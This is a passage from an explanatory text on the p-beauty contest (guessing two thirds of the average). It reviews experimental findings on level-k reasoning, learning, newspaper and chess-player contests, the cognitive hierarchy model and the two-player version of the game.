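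However, the intervals are fairly wide. With a multiplier of two thirds, they contain 24 of the 38 whole numbers from 13 to 50, so someone who picked a number in that range at random would probably choose one inside an interval. The clusters are good evidence about the group, but they do not show that a particular player who guessed 31 took one step from 50.

Nagel reports that players' written comments also seem to support the model. The details are in her earlier discussion paper, *Experimental Results on Interactive Competitive Guessing* (1993). The economist Dale Stahl reanalysed her data with different statistical methods and confirmed most of her conclusions.

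These players did well with shallow reasoning. The best guess was about 25 when the multiplier was two thirds and about 13.5 when it was one half, both in the level-2 interval. Many players therefore guessed close to the best response to the others' actual guesses. With a multiplier of two thirds, a player who took five steps would have guessed 6.6, much further from the target.

### Starting from 50 or from 100

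If players spent a few rounds eliminating guesses from 100 downwards and then chose the highest number left, their guesses would cluster around 66.7, 44.4, 29.6 and 19.8 when the multiplier is two thirds. Nagel also tested for these clusters and did not find them. A multiplier of one half would not have allowed this test, because the series starting from 100 (50, 25, 12.5) is the same as the series starting from 50 (25, 12.5) with one extra step at the front.

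The two series are close together, which weakens the test somewhat. The numbers 29.6 and 19.8 lie just below the level-1 and level-2 intervals, so the result depends on people preferring guesses such as 33 and 22 to ones such as 30 and 20.

A more serious problem is that a player who eliminates guesses has no reason to choose the highest one left. Suppose she completes one round of elimination, which leaves the numbers from 0 to 66.7, and assumes that the others will spread their guesses evenly over this range. She then expects an average of 33.3 and guesses 22.2. A level-2 player makes the same guess without eliminating anything. When the multiplier is below 1, one round of elimination followed by a best response always gives the same number as two steps from 50, so no amount of data on guesses alone could distinguish the two kinds of reasoning.

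The sessions with a multiplier of 4/3 help distinguish elimination from steps of best response, because they give a player nothing to eliminate. If she assumes that the others spread their guesses over the whole range, she guesses 66.7, and she cannot reach 88.9 by further elimination. Steps of best response work as before, but now lead upwards from 50 to 66.7 and then to 88.9.

Most players did guess above 50, and the median of 66 was almost exactly the level-1 guess. The guesses again clustered around the predicted numbers, and Nagel concluded that the first and second steps from 50 play a significant role whatever the multiplier. A series that starts from 100 cannot explain these clusters, because it stays at 100. One simple rule therefore describes first guesses with all three multipliers, whereas elimination cannot explain the guesses with one of them. Some people may eliminate guesses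 when they can and use another method when they cannot, but the data can be explained without assuming this.

### Why a low guess can pass for elimination

When the multiplier is two thirds, a player who guesses 22 may only have multiplied 50 by two thirds twice, without noticing that any guess dominates another. Her guess survives three rounds of elimination, but that doesn't show that she carried them out or did the reasoning about other players that each round requires.

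The same is true at every level. A level-k guess always survives one more round than the number of steps the player took, so a guess of 33 survives two rounds and a guess of 14.8 survives four. Even a guess of 50, which takes no strategic thinking, survives the first round. With a multiplier of 0.9 it survives six rounds, because each round lowers the ceiling by only a tenth, to 53.1 after the sixth. The number of rounds a guess survives depends on the multiplier and on where the player started, so it is a poor measure of how far she reasoned.

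### Four periods of play

From the second period on, the players knew all the earlier guesses. They lowered their guesses from one period to the next in 163 of 201 cases with a multiplier of two thirds, and in 135 of 144 cases with a multiplier of one half. The table gives the median guess in each session, with the average in brackets.

| Multiplier and session | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 |
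|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2, session 1 | 17 (23.7) | 7 (10.9) | 3 (5.3) | 2 (8.1) |
| 1/2, session 2 | 30 (33.2) | 10 (12.1) | 3.3 (3.8) | 0.57 (13.0) |
| 1/2, session 3 | 14 (24.2) | 6 (10.2) | 2.1 (2.4) | 0.33 (0.4) |
| 2/3, session 4 | 33 (39.7) | 29 (28.6) | 14 (20.2) | 10 (16.7) |
| 2/3, session 5 | 35 (37.7) | 17 (20.2) | 9 (10.0) | 3 (3.2) |
| 2/3, session 6 | 28 (32.9) | 18 (20.3) | 10 (16.7) | 8 (8.3) |
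| 2/3, session 7 | 33 (36.4) | 20 (26.5) | 12.5 (16.7) | 8 (8.7) |

The median guess fell in every session and every period, and it fell proportionally faster with a multiplier of one half. In the fourth period, more than half of the guesses with that multiplier were below 1, but only three of the 48 players guessed zero. With two thirds, only one of the 67 players guessed below 1. Zero was never the best guess, because the target kept falling but stayed above zero.

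When the multiplier was 4/3, the best guess was 100 from the second period onwards. Sixteen per cent of players chose it in the second period, 59 per cent in the third and 68 per cent in the fourth. Some of the others said they were trying to bring the average back down, or that their share of a split prize was too small to be worth giving the obvious answer.

In two of the seven sessions with a multiplier below 1, the average rose in the fourth period although the median kept falling. In session 2, the average jumped from 3.8 to 13.0 while the median dropped to 0.57. A few very high guesses can cause this, since two guesses of 100 in a group of 16 add 12.5 to the average. Nagel suggests that the all-or-nothing prize may encourage such guesses, because a player who does not expect to win loses nothing by guessing wildly.

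Duffy and Nagel (1997), in *On the Robustness of Behaviour in Experimental 'Beauty Contest' Games*, compared versions of the game in which the target was a fraction of the average, the median or the highest guess. A few extreme guesses barely affect the median, so if they were the main reason people stay above zero, the median version should have produced much lower guesses. According to Nagel, first guesses in the median and average versions did not differ significantly, and fourth-period guesses were only slightly lower with the median. Outliers therefore slow the fall in guesses a little but do not explain why first guesses are so high.

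### Two steps from the last average

Falling guesses might mean that players reason more deeply with each period. To test this, Nagel counted the steps of reasoning behind each later guess from the previous period's average instead of from 50. A one-step guess is the multiplier times that average, which is the best response for a player who expects the others to repeat their guesses. A two-step guess is the best response for a player who expects the others to make one-step guesses.

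In session 7, for example, the first-period average was 36.4. Two steps from that average give 16.2, and the second-period target was 17.7. The second-period average was 26.5. Two steps from that give 11.8, and the third-period target was 11.1. A player who always took two steps would have been close to the target both times, and her guesses would have fallen steadily although her reasoning never changed.

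The table shows the percentage distribution of guesses in the four sessions with a multiplier of two thirds. Each guess counts towards the nearest step.

| Steps from the last average | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above the last average | 13.4 | 10.5 | 6.0 |
| 0 | 14.9 | 7.5 | 3.0 |
| 1 | 20.9 | 16.4 | 10.4 |
| 2 | 31.3 | 46.2 | 47.8 |
| 3 | 11.9 | 17.9 | 25.3 |
| More than 3 | 7.5 | 1.5 | 7.5 |

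Two steps was the most common depth in all three periods, and the same was true with a multiplier of one half. Nagel took this as evidence against the idea that players reason more deeply as they gain experience.

The typical player did not go beyond two steps, but a growing minority may have done so near the end. With a multiplier of two thirds, the share of guesses at three steps or more was 19 per cent in the second and third periods and 33 per cent in the fourth. With a multiplier of one half, it was 29 per cent in the second period, 17 per cent in the third and 44 per cent in the fourth. In three of the seven sessions, three steps had become at least as common as any other depth by the fourth period.

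The steps are also less meaningful in later periods than in the first. Later guesses no longer clustered around the predicted numbers, and most players wrote only that the average would fall, with fewer exact calculations than before. A player who thinks "lower than last time, and probably lower than the others expect" could easily guess a number two steps below the last average without reasoning through both steps.

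### Correcting the last mistake

Nagel therefore proposed a simpler account of the later periods that requires no reasoning about other players. It belongs to a family of models that Reinhard Selten and Joachim Buchta call learning direction theory. Players look back at the last period, work out whether they guessed too high or too low, and adjust in the direction that would have done better.

She applied this to the ratio between a player's guess and the previous average, which she called the adjustment factor. For the first period, she used 50 in place of the previous average. Suppose a player in session 7 began with 33. The player's factor was 33 ÷ 50, or 0.66. The target was 24.3, so the ideal factor was 0.49 and the player's was too high. The theory predicts that the player will use a factor below 0.66 next time. Since the last average was 36.4, that means a guess below 24.

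Another player in the same session might have begun with 10, a factor of 0.2. That was too low, so he should raise his factor and guess more than 7.3. A guess of 8 would fit the theory, because 8 is a larger share of 36.4 than 10 is of 50. The theory can therefore account for falling guesses even among players who had been too low.

Nagel left out players who had just won something and checked the prediction for the rest. On average, 73 per cent of their adjustments went in the predicted direction, ranging from 67 to 78 per cent across the seven sessions. She compared this with the hypothesis that players lower their factor every time, as they would if they were reasoning more deeply. This alternative fitted 58 per cent of the adjustments on average and did worse than the learning theory in every session.

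The comparison supports her account, but 73 per cent overstates how much players learned. If players chose their factors partly at random, a player whose factor was unusually high in one period would probably have a lower one in the next, even if they had learned nothing. The theory also predicts only the direction of a change, not its size, so it cannot be used to predict how fast a group should approach zero.

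### Longer games and smaller groups

Ho, Camerer and Weigelt (1998), in *Iterated Dominance and Iterated Best Response in Experimental "p-Beauty Contests"*, had groups of three or seven people play for ten periods. Some groups chose numbers from 0 to 100 with a multiplier of 0.7 or 0.9, so no finite number of rounds of elimination leaves only zero. Others chose numbers from 100 to 200 with a multiplier of 1.1 or 1.3, where elimination ends quickly. With 1.3, the average is at least 100, so the target is at least 130 and the first round eliminates every number below that. The second round eliminates numbers below 169, and the third leaves only 200. With 1.1, elimination takes eight rounds.

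The first guesses were far from equilibrium in both kinds of game and moved towards it over the ten periods. Most people did not solve the game at first sight, even when three rounds of elimination were enough to solve it.

Groups of seven came closer to equilibrium than groups of three. Grosskopf and Nagel (2007), in *Rational Reasoning or Adaptive Behavior?*, connect this to a single player's influence on the result. Among the versions they compare, guesses approach equilibrium fastest when the target depends on the median, which one person can hardly move. Guesses approach it slowest in small groups and when the target depends on the highest guess, which one person can set alone.

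### Convergence without deeper reasoning

If everyone in the two-thirds game took exactly one step from the last average in every later period, choosing two-thirds of it, the group's average would fall from 36.7 in the first period to 24.5 in the second, 16.3 in the third and 10.9 in the fourth. The actual averages across Nagel's four sessions were 23.9, 15.9 and 9.2. Individual players varied widely around these figures, but the group moved almost as if everyone had taken one step each time. We should therefore expect convergence towards zero even from people who never learn to reason any further, as long as they see the last average.

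A fall in guesses would be better evidence of deeper reasoning if players had no previous average to follow. Weber (2003), in *'Learning' with no feedback in a competitive guessing game*, had people play ten periods without telling them any results until the end. Their first guesses were similar to those in other experiments, but the average had fallen significantly by the tenth period. Since the players had received no new information, they must have changed their guesses by thinking about the game again. They may have understood it better, or they may have expected the others to guess lower with repetition and lowered their own guesses in response. The falling average alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

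Runco (2012), in *Estimating depth of reasoning in a repeated guessing game with no feedback*, used a statistical model to assign each of Weber's players a level in every period. Most players stayed at the same level or moved up one or two levels between periods. Level-0 and level-1 players were more likely to move up than those at levels 2 and 3, and in some versions of the model, players at the highest levels often dropped back. Runco concludes that repetition alone makes people more sophisticated in small steps. This differs from Nagel's finding of a constant depth partly because Nagel measured depth from the previous round's average, which was itself falling, while Weber's players never saw an average.

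Grosskopf and Nagel found much less learning without feedback when people played in pairs. With two players, the target is always below the midpoint between the two guesses, so the lower guess wins and zero can never lose. The same two people played together for ten periods. After each period, some saw the other player's guess and their own winnings, some saw only their winnings, and some got no feedback.

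| Feedback after each period | Players | Guessing zero in period 10 | Pairs with a significant decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other player's guess and own winnings | 34 | 73.5% | 76.5% |
| Own winnings only | 46 | 26.1% | 21.7% |
| None | 52 | 25.0% | 7.7% |

Players who saw their opponent's guess learned to choose low numbers. After a loss, 75 per cent of them lowered their guess in the next period, compared with 54 per cent of players who knew only that they had lost and 50 per cent of those who had no feedback. Knowing about a loss therefore helped little unless players also knew the guess that had beaten them.

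Many of the players who reached zero did not seem to know why it worked. One wrote in the tenth period that the other player had always won with zero and that he wanted to see whether he would too. Eight players first reached zero by copying an opponent who had just won with it, and three of them later moved away from it. The six players who went straight to zero after losing to a higher number all stayed there.

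After the ten periods in pairs, Grosskopf and Nagel had everyone in the session play as one large group. Players who had received full feedback raised their guesses, which would make sense if they had understood that zero always wins in a pair but may lose in a group. To check, the researchers had 36 other players play four periods as a group first and then ten in pairs. Players who understood the difference should have lowered their guesses when they moved to pairs, but most raised them. The increase therefore looks like a general tendency to restart at a higher number whenever a new game begins. Only a minority behaved as if they understood both games. Six of the 36 went from a positive guess in the group to zero in the pair, and eight of the 34 with full feedback went from zero in the pair to a positive guess in the group.

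Ho, Camerer and Weigelt saw something similar when their players switched from one kind of game to the other. Experienced players guessed no differently from beginners in the first period of the new game, though they then approached the equilibrium faster. Over ten periods of falling guesses, they had learned what to do once guesses started to change, but not how to work out the answer in advance.

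Feedback may even hinder that kind of understanding. Rick and Weber (2010) found in three experiments, reported in *Meaningful learning and transfer of learning in games played repeatedly without feedback*, that people can learn iterated dominance without feedback and then apply it to new games with a similar structure. People who had played the first game with feedback typically did not carry over what they had learned. Asking players to explain their choices had much the same effect as withholding feedback, and Rick and Weber think that both encourage people to think harder about the game. That cannot be the whole explanation, because Grosskopf and Nagel asked all their players for explanations, and the guesses of those without feedback still showed no overall decline in ten periods. But Rick and Weber's results do mean that the groups whose guesses fall fastest do not necessarily understand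 the game best.

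## Newspaper and other public contests

Nagel's students had about five minutes to choose a number and played for roughly $13. In 1997, three publications ran the same game for their readers, who had at least a week to think and could win much larger prizes. The behavioural economist Richard Thaler ran one contest in the *Financial Times*, and Antoni Bosch-Domènech and Nagel ran another in the Spanish business daily *Expansión*. Neither side knew of the other's plans. Reinhard Selten and Nagel followed a few months later in *Spektrum der Wissenschaft*, the German edition of *Scientific American*. *One, Two, (Three), Infinity* (Nagel, Bosch-Domènech and colleagues, 1999) analyses all three contests together with fourteen smaller experiments.

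### Three contests and 7,900 entries

| | *Financial Times* | *Expansión* | *Spektrum* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entries | 1,476 | 3,696 | 2,728 |
| Numbers allowed | Whole numbers, 0 to 100 | Any number, 1 to 100 | Any number, 0 to 100 |
| Time to enter | 13 days | 1 week | 2 weeks |
| Prize | Two return business-class flights to New York or Chicago | 100,000 pesetas (about $800) | 1,000 marks (about $600) |
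| Average guess | 18.91 | 25.47 | 22.08 |
| Target | 12.61 | 16.98 | 14.72 |
| Winning number | 13 | 16.99 | 14.7 |

All three averages were below 32.9, the lowest first-period average in Nagel's student sessions with a multiplier of two thirds.

A lawyer for the *Financial Times* thought that allowing decimals would make the contest a game of pure luck, and therefore an illegal gamble, so Thaler had to ask for whole numbers. Entrants also had to explain their choice in no more than 25 words, because the lawyer believed the explanations could show a court that the game required skill. The judges would break ties by picking the best explanation.

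Some of these differences may have affected the guesses. The *Financial Times* illustrated the rules with an example in which 20 was the winning number, and its readers submitted far fewer guesses above 50 than readers of the other two publications. When Nagel and colleagues excluded guesses above 50, they found no significant difference between the British and German results. Having to write an explanation probably mattered less. In *Expansión*, where comments were optional, entrants who commented guessed 25.2 on average and the rest guessed 25.5. Guesses sent by letter and by e-mail were also similar.

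Readers could also talk to each other. One *Expansión* entrant started a chain letter asking people to submit 100, so that he could win with a higher number than anyone else expected. He would have needed about 76 accomplices to raise the target by one point. Nagel and colleagues found similar attempts in all three contests, but they had little effect apart from an unusual number of 100s.

### Clusters at 33, 22 and the equilibrium

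The most popular numbers in all three contests were 33, 22 and the equilibrium, which was 0 in *Spektrum*, 1 in *Expansión* and either 0 or 1 in the *Financial Times*. Nagel's students had already clustered at 33 and 22, but none of them had chosen 0 in the first period.

In her original test for clusters, Nagel chose the intervals around the predicted numbers herself. With nearly 8,000 guesses, she and her colleagues could estimate the clusters' positions from the data. They treated the guesses as a mixture of four bell curves and an even spread from 0 to 100. They fixed the centre of one curve at 1, to represent players at or near the equilibrium, and estimated the other three centres without restricting them. The estimates were 33.5, 22.9 and 13.5, close to the 33.3, 22.2 and 14.8 expected from one, two and three steps of best response starting at 50.

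The third match is less convincing than the first two. The targets in the three contests lay between 12.6 and 17, so a reader who correctly estimated other people's guesses would also have chosen a number around 14. Some readers reached such numbers without counting steps. In the *Spektrum* contest, 21 entrants reported that they had first tried the game on friends, relatives or school classes. About half of them submitted a number between 12 and 17, compared with 14 per cent of all entrants. One of them had organised an internet contest with 150 players, where the winning number was 14.81. He submitted 14.2 to *Spektrum* and narrowly lost to 14.7. Others built spreadsheets with many imaginary guesses at 33 and 22 and calculated the best response.

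Nagel and colleagues found no notable clusters between the third step and the equilibrium, and no comment from anyone who had stopped after exactly four steps. People who reach the second or third step seem to notice that the same argument applies repeatedly, and go straight to the equilibrium. The paper's title refers to this jump.

### Readers who found the equilibrium

A mathematics class at a school in Göttingen wrote to *Spektrum* about how it had chosen its number. About half the pupils wanted to submit their favourite numbers. One pupil pointed out that nothing above 66⅔ could win. Another suggested multiplying 33⅓ by two thirds, and then by two thirds again, and the first replied that there was no reason to stop there. The class then argued about how many other entrants would notice this. One girl supposed that the magazine's readers were quite sophisticated, and the class submitted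 0.0228623.

Guessing too low was a common mistake among readers who understood the game. Nagel and colleagues took a random sample of 50 *Spektrum* comments that described the whole chain of reasoning down to zero. Of these 50 entrants, 21 chose a number from 0 to 1, and another 19 chose a number above 1 but below 10. The target was 14.7, so at least 40 of the 50 guessed too low.

Entrants who knew the equilibrium and chose it lost in all three contests, and did worse than people who had stopped after two steps. A guess of 22 missed the *Spektrum* target by about 7, while zero missed it by nearly 15, and 22 was also closer than zero in the other two contests. If half the entrants had guessed zero and the rest had averaged 33, the target would still have been 11.

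Nagel and colleagues suggest that choosing zero can itself reflect limited reasoning. They compare it to false consensus, the tendency to assume that other people think as we do. The 29 entrants who moved up from zero avoided the full error, but most still overestimated how many others had followed the same argument.

### Students, economists and game theorists

Nagel and colleagues used the same statistical model to compare newspaper readers with other groups. The table shows the estimated percentage of guesses in each cluster. The "near zero" category includes some guesses as high as 10.

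| Group | Guesses | Near 33 | Near 22 | Near 15 | Near zero | Spread evenly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students in the laboratory | 86 | 38 | 18 | 10 | 0 | 34 |
| Students in class, 5 minutes | 138 | 20 | 27 | 9 | 14 | 31 |
| Students at home, 1 week | 119 | 22 | 12 | 36 | 7 | 23 |
| Economists and game theorists | 146 | 17 | 10 | 8 | 55 | 11 |
| Internet newsgroup | 150 | 12 | 19 | 13 | 30 | 25 |
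| Newspaper readers | 7,889 | 11 | 23 | 12 | 27 | 27 |

The groups differ much more in how many people belong to each cluster than in where the clusters lie. Training has the clearest effect. More than half of the guesses from economists and game theorists, a group that included 54 students on a game theory course, were near zero. The percentages for the smaller groups are rough. For the economists and game theorists, the curve labelled "near 33" centred on 38 and was very wide.

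Nagel and colleagues conclude that having more time makes people somewhat more likely to choose the equilibrium. They point out that about 7 per cent of the students who took the game home chose it, compared with none of the Bonn students in the laboratory. But the second and third rows of the table offer a closer comparison, because those students took the same kind of economics course at the same university in Barcelona. Those with only five minutes guessed near zero twice as often as those with a week. The week seems instead to have increased the share of guesses near 15, from 9 to 36 per cent. It also gave students time to ask around, and nobody prevented them from talking to each other. More time may therefore improve people's estimates of the target without leading more of them to the equilibrium.

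### The Danish contest in *Politiken*

The largest contest, on the website of the Danish newspaper *Politiken*, drew 19,196 entrants, or about one in every 280 Danes. Øvlisen (2009) analysed the experiment with his supervisor, Jean-Robert Tyran, and describes it in his University of Copenhagen doctoral thesis, *Essays in Bounded Rationality and Strategic Interaction*. The average guess was 32.41 and the target 21.61. Four people guessed 21.6 and shared the prize of 5,000 kroner.

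Some popular accounts give the average as about 22 and the winning number as about 14. Those figures come from a repeat of the game about a year later, in which 1,625 of the original entrants took part. The exact average was 21.66, which made the target 14.44. The entrants had learned the earlier result, and their new average was almost exactly two thirds of the old one, as if everyone had reasoned one step further.

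In the first *Politiken* contest, only about 2 per cent of entrants chose zero, whereas Øvlisen puts the share of equilibrium choices in the earlier newspaper contests at 6 to 12 per cent. Guesses clustered at 33 and 22, as in the earlier contests, but also at 67, and 8.4 per cent of all guesses were 66.7 or higher.

*Politiken* and *Expansión* both gave their readers a week, so time to think cannot explain the difference. *Expansión* is for people interested in business, while *Politiken* has a broad readership, and anyone who visited its website could enter. Øvlisen and Tyran matched some entrants to Danish government records. Among about 2,600 of them, those who had completed high school guessed three to four points closer to the target than those who had not, after allowing for age, sex and income.

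Even in this contest, men and better-educated people were overrepresented. In the matched sample, 71 per cent of entrants were men, and about half of entrants had completed high school, compared with 32 per cent of all Danes. But willingness to play again seems to have been unrelated to people's original guesses. When Øvlisen and Tyran invited all the entrants back, 7,635 returned, and their original guesses had the same distribution as those of the people who did not return.

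Self-selection therefore affects results mainly through who sees the contest and decides to enter. Ledoux's puzzle-solvers were an extreme case, with a target of only 9 per cent of the maximum.

### Six thousand chess players

Chess players guessed much like newspaper readers when Bühren and Frank invited visitors to a chess news site to play the game, although chess players are used to thinking several moves ahead and anticipating an opponent's replies. The average was 32.2 and the target 21.48, almost the same as in *Politiken*. The 28 grandmasters averaged 32.96, slightly higher than everyone else, although Palacios-Huerta and Volij had found in 2007 that grandmasters always chose the equilibrium in another game where most people do not.

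Chess ratings had little to do with the guesses. In Bühren and Frank's preliminary analysis, a player rated 200 points higher guessed about one number lower. Strong players could still have had an advantage if they recognised the equilibrium but correctly predicted that others would not. Their guesses would then have been closer to the target, but a player rated 333 points higher came only one number closer.

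Two of the three winners said they had expected most people to guess near 33.3, so they chose two thirds of that. The third, like the careful *Spektrum* readers, first tried the question on several groups of people.

Grandmasters might have guessed high because they were playing against amateurs. To test this, Bühren and Frank (2012) ran a second round in which people played only against others with similar ratings. All the players knew the target from the first round, so guesses should have fallen, and they should have fallen most among strong players if those players had guessed high because of weaker opponents. Instead, the stronger players lowered their guesses less. Bühren and Frank conclude in *Chess Players Performance Beyond 64 Squares* that grandmasters act much like other people in this game, even against opponents of their own strength, and that their skills are largely specific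 to chess.

### The cognitive hierarchy model

Entrants to the newspaper contests included people who picked a favourite number, people who reasoned one or two steps, and people who knew the equilibrium. A level-k player ignores this variety because she assumes that everyone else reasons exactly one step less than she does. Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, proposed a model in which players expect others to reason at a mixture of levels.

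Level-0 players choose at random. Every other player best-responds to a mix of all the levels below her own. She knows how common those levels are relative to one another, but she believes nobody else reasons as far as she does. Camerer and colleagues justify this assumption partly with evidence that people are overconfident about their relative skill.

The model also needs to specify how many players there are at each level. Each further step requires more working memory, so Camerer and colleagues assume that players become scarcer at higher levels. They use a Poisson distribution, in which the share of players at level *k* is

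*f*(*k*) = e^(−τ) × τ^*k* ÷ *k*!

The single parameter τ (tau) is the average number of steps that players take. If τ is 1.5, about 22 per cent of players are at level 0, 33 per cent at level 1 and 25 per cent at level 2.

The guesses below assume a multiplier of two thirds and a group large enough for a player to ignore her own effect on the average. A level-1 player expects an average of 50 and guesses 33.3. A level-2 player knows that there are 1.5 level-1 players for every level-0 player, so she expects 40 per cent of the others to average 50 and 60 per cent to guess 33.3. She therefore expects an overall average of 40 and guesses 26.7. A level-3 player also takes level-2 players into account, expects an average of 35.9 and guesses 23.9. The table continues the calculation and gives the level-k guesses for comparison.

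| Level | Share of players | Average she expects | Guess, cognitive hierarchy | Guess, level-k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22.3% | – | 50 | 50 |
| 1 | 33.5% | 50 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 2 | 25.1% | 40 | 26.7 | 22.2 |
| 3 | 12.6% | 35.9 | 23.9 | 14.8 |
| 4 | 4.7% | 34.3 | 22.8 | 9.9 |
| 5 | 1.4% | 33.7 | 22.5 | 6.6 |

The average over all levels is 33.5, which puts the target at 22.3. Guesses in the cognitive hierarchy approach this target as the level rises and never fall below it. A level-4 player correctly accounts for 93 per cent of the population. Including the players she overlooks would change her expectations very little, because they are few and their guesses are close to her own.

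In the level-k model, guesses keep falling towards zero as the level rises. If each level is as common as in the cognitive hierarchy model, the level-k average is 30.3 and the target is 20.2. The level-2 player comes closest, and players at higher levels guess too low. A level-5 player guesses 6.6 because she expects everyone else to guess 9.9, although fewer than one player in twenty does. More steps of reasoning make players' beliefs more accurate in the cognitive hierarchy model but less accurate in the level-k model.

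### How well the model fits

Camerer and colleagues estimated τ separately for 24 guessing-game data sets, choosing the value that best reproduced the average guess in each. The estimates had a mean of 1.61 and a median of 1.30 (the paper's table swaps these labels). The researchers recommend 1.5 as a general-purpose value for games that people play only once.

That value works well for *Politiken* and the chess players. The calculation above gives an average of 33.5 and a target of 22.3, and both contests had averages just above 32 and targets near 21.5. It fails for the three newspaper contests of 1997. Someone using it in the *Financial Times* contest would have guessed 22, but the winning number was 13.

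A higher τ can correct the average. This table compares the actual guesses with the model's best fit for three groups.

| | German students | Newspaper readers, 1997 | Game theorists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated τ | 1.1 | 3.0 | 3.7 |
| Average guess: actual (model) | 37.2 (36.9) | 23.0 (23.0) | 19.1 (19.1) |
| Standard deviation: actual (model) | 20.0 (19.4) | 20.2 (10.6) | 21.8 (9.2) |
| Most common guess: actual (model) | 25 (34) | 1 (24) | 0 (16) |

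The averages match because Camerer and colleagues chose τ to fit them. The standard deviation, which measures how widely the guesses spread, is a better test. For the students, the model predicts it almost exactly. For newspaper readers and game theorists, the model predicts only about half the actual spread and completely misses the most common guess.

No level in the model leads to a guess of zero. With τ at 3, even the highest levels guess about 16, and only the 5 per cent of players who choose at random can guess below 15. The model therefore predicts that fewer than one newspaper reader in a hundred will guess below 15, while Nagel and colleagues estimated that more than a quarter guessed near zero. These readers lowered the average, and the model can match it only by overstating how many steps of reasoning everyone else did.

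In the two-player game, the lower guess always wins, so the model predicts that every player above level 0 will choose zero. More people choose zero with two players than with three, but Camerer and colleagues acknowledge that the number is well below the model's prediction.

The model does better when the aim is to predict behaviour in many kinds of game. Camerer and colleagues tested it on five further collections of experiments, with more than fifty games. For each collection, they estimated τ from the other four and used it to predict people's choices. The predictions were more accurate than Nash equilibrium for all five, but only slightly for the one in which twelve players decided separately whether to enter a market with room for only some of them. People's choices in that game were already close to equilibrium.

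Players in the model also always work out their best response correctly. *Heterogeneous quantal response equilibrium and cognitive hierarchies* (2009) treats the cognitive hierarchy as a special case of a broader model, in which players choose better options more often but not always. Its experiments found significant evidence of such noisy choices and, in some games, of players underestimating how well others respond to incentives.

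### What the free parameter leaves open

The model does not explain why τ is 1.1 for one group and 3.0 for another. Camerer and colleagues expect that people weigh the benefit of thinking further against the effort. In one version of the game, raising the payment from $1 to $4 per period roughly doubled the estimate of τ, although only 14 people played for the higher amount. Across a range of games, students at Caltech, a highly selective science university, took about half a step of reasoning more than students at a nearby community college.

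However, ability and success do not always raise the estimate. It was 1.0 for 20 chief executives, 1.1 for a group of 80-year-olds and 1.6 for American high school students. Because the sample of chief executives was so small, their true figure could be from 0.3 to 1.8. Portfolio managers scored 2.8, which might reflect their skill or their experience of anticipating other investors.

A player's level also combines how far she can reason with how far she thinks others do. A *Spektrum* reader who had worked out the equilibrium but submitted 16 would get the same level as someone who submitted 16 after averaging a few lower levels and never thought of zero.

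## Versions in which the others' rationality does not matter

To separate players who never thought of zero from those who found it but doubted the others' rationality, researchers need a game in which zero is the right choice whatever anyone else does. The two-thirds-of-the-average game becomes such a game when only two people play, with no other change to the rules.

### Why the lower guess always wins

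The average of two guesses is the midpoint between them. The target is two thirds of that, so it lies below the midpoint unless both players guess zero. Every number below the midpoint is closer to the lower guess than to the higher one, so the lower guess wins. The same is true for any multiplier below 1.

Suppose Ann expects Ben to guess 50. In a large group she might guess 33, and in this two-player game that would beat him. The table compares how guesses of 33 and zero do if Ben guesses something other than 50.

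| Ben's guess | If Ann guesses 33 | If Ann guesses 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | Target 27.7, Ann wins | Target 16.7, Ann wins |
| 33 | Target 22, they share | Target 11, Ann wins |
| 20 | Target 17.7, Ben wins | Target 6.7, Ann wins |
| 0 | Target 11, Ben wins | Target 0, they share |

A guess of zero only has to be closer to the target than the other player's guess, but it can look like a poor choice because it often misses by a wide margin. If Ann guesses zero and Ben guesses 50, the target is 16.7, so Ann misses by 16.7 and Ben misses by 33.3.

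In the two-player game, a guess of zero beats any positive guess and shares the prize with another zero. A positive guess never does better than zero would, and it does worse whenever the other player's guess is equal or lower. Zero therefore weakly dominates every other guess, and one round of elimination removes them all.

Zero only weakly dominates 33, because both do equally well when Ben guesses above 33. Ann could therefore defend 33 if she were certain that he would guess higher. Doubting his rationality would not be enough, because she should prefer zero if she gives any probability to Ben guessing 33 or less. Doubts about the others' rationality are a good reason to guess above zero in a large group, but never against a single opponent.

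### Guesses in pairs and in groups of eighteen

Grosskopf and Nagel (2008) introduced this version in *The two-person beauty contest* and found that most players miss the correct answer, zero. Only 13 of 132 first-year students in Barcelona, about 10 per cent, chose it in the first period. The students guessed about 36 on average, and 21 per cent guessed above 50. Professionals at conferences on decision-making did better, guessing about 22 on average, but only 37 per cent chose zero.

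Another 36 students from the same population played in groups of 18. In *Three Very Simple Games and What It Takes to Solve Them*, Rydval, Ortmann and Ostatnický (2008) compare their first guesses with those made in pairs. In the large groups, about 10 per cent of students chose a dominated guess (one above 66.7), compared with the 33 per cent expected from random guessing. In pairs, 90 per cent chose a dominated guess, close to the 99 per cent expected by chance. The students in large groups look much more rational when judged by dominance, but the guesses themselves hardly differed, and those in pairs were if anything slightly higher. The students seem to have treated both games alike, even though numbers that are reasonable in a group of 18 are mistakes in a pair.

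Grosskopf and Nagel conclude that players do not look for dominant or dominated guesses. Like the students in Nagel's first experiment, they start from a number that stands out, such as 50, and choose a guess in response to it.

There are two reasons to be careful with these results. The prize was only 100 pesetas (about 64 cents) per period in the early sessions and one euro in the later ones. Rydval and colleagues also point out that the students knew they would face the same opponent for ten periods, so they may have used the first to experiment. However, a player who understands the game has nothing to learn by experimenting, because zero is the best choice against every opponent.

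Players' guesses after losing also suggest that they had not understood. When they could see the guess that had just beaten them, their next guess was still above it in 79 of 124 cases. One player worked out in the seventh period that the lower number always wins and that zero is the lowest number available. Another player, who learned only whether he had won, chose 17 in the tenth period because it was the date of a special day in his life.

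### Presenting the same game in a familiar form

These players may have been unable to reason strategically, or they may not have known what game they were playing. *The control of game form recognition in experiments* (Chou, McConnell and colleagues, 2009) argues for the second explanation. The researchers varied how they presented the two-player game to see whether people could recognise its "game form", the relationships between the possible choices, outcomes and payoffs.

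Some players failed to recognise the game in its usual abstract form. When Chou and colleagues turned it into a simple equivalent game with a familiar setting, players chose the weakly dominant strategy. The researchers conclude that people can make strategic decisions, and that experimenters lose the control they need to test game theory if players do not understand the game as intended.

The result shows that people care about dominance and can act on it. But in the ordinary version, a player has to work out for herself that the two-thirds rule means the lower number wins. If a familiar presentation makes this clear, her success does not show that she could have worked it out alone.

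### Choosing between two numbers

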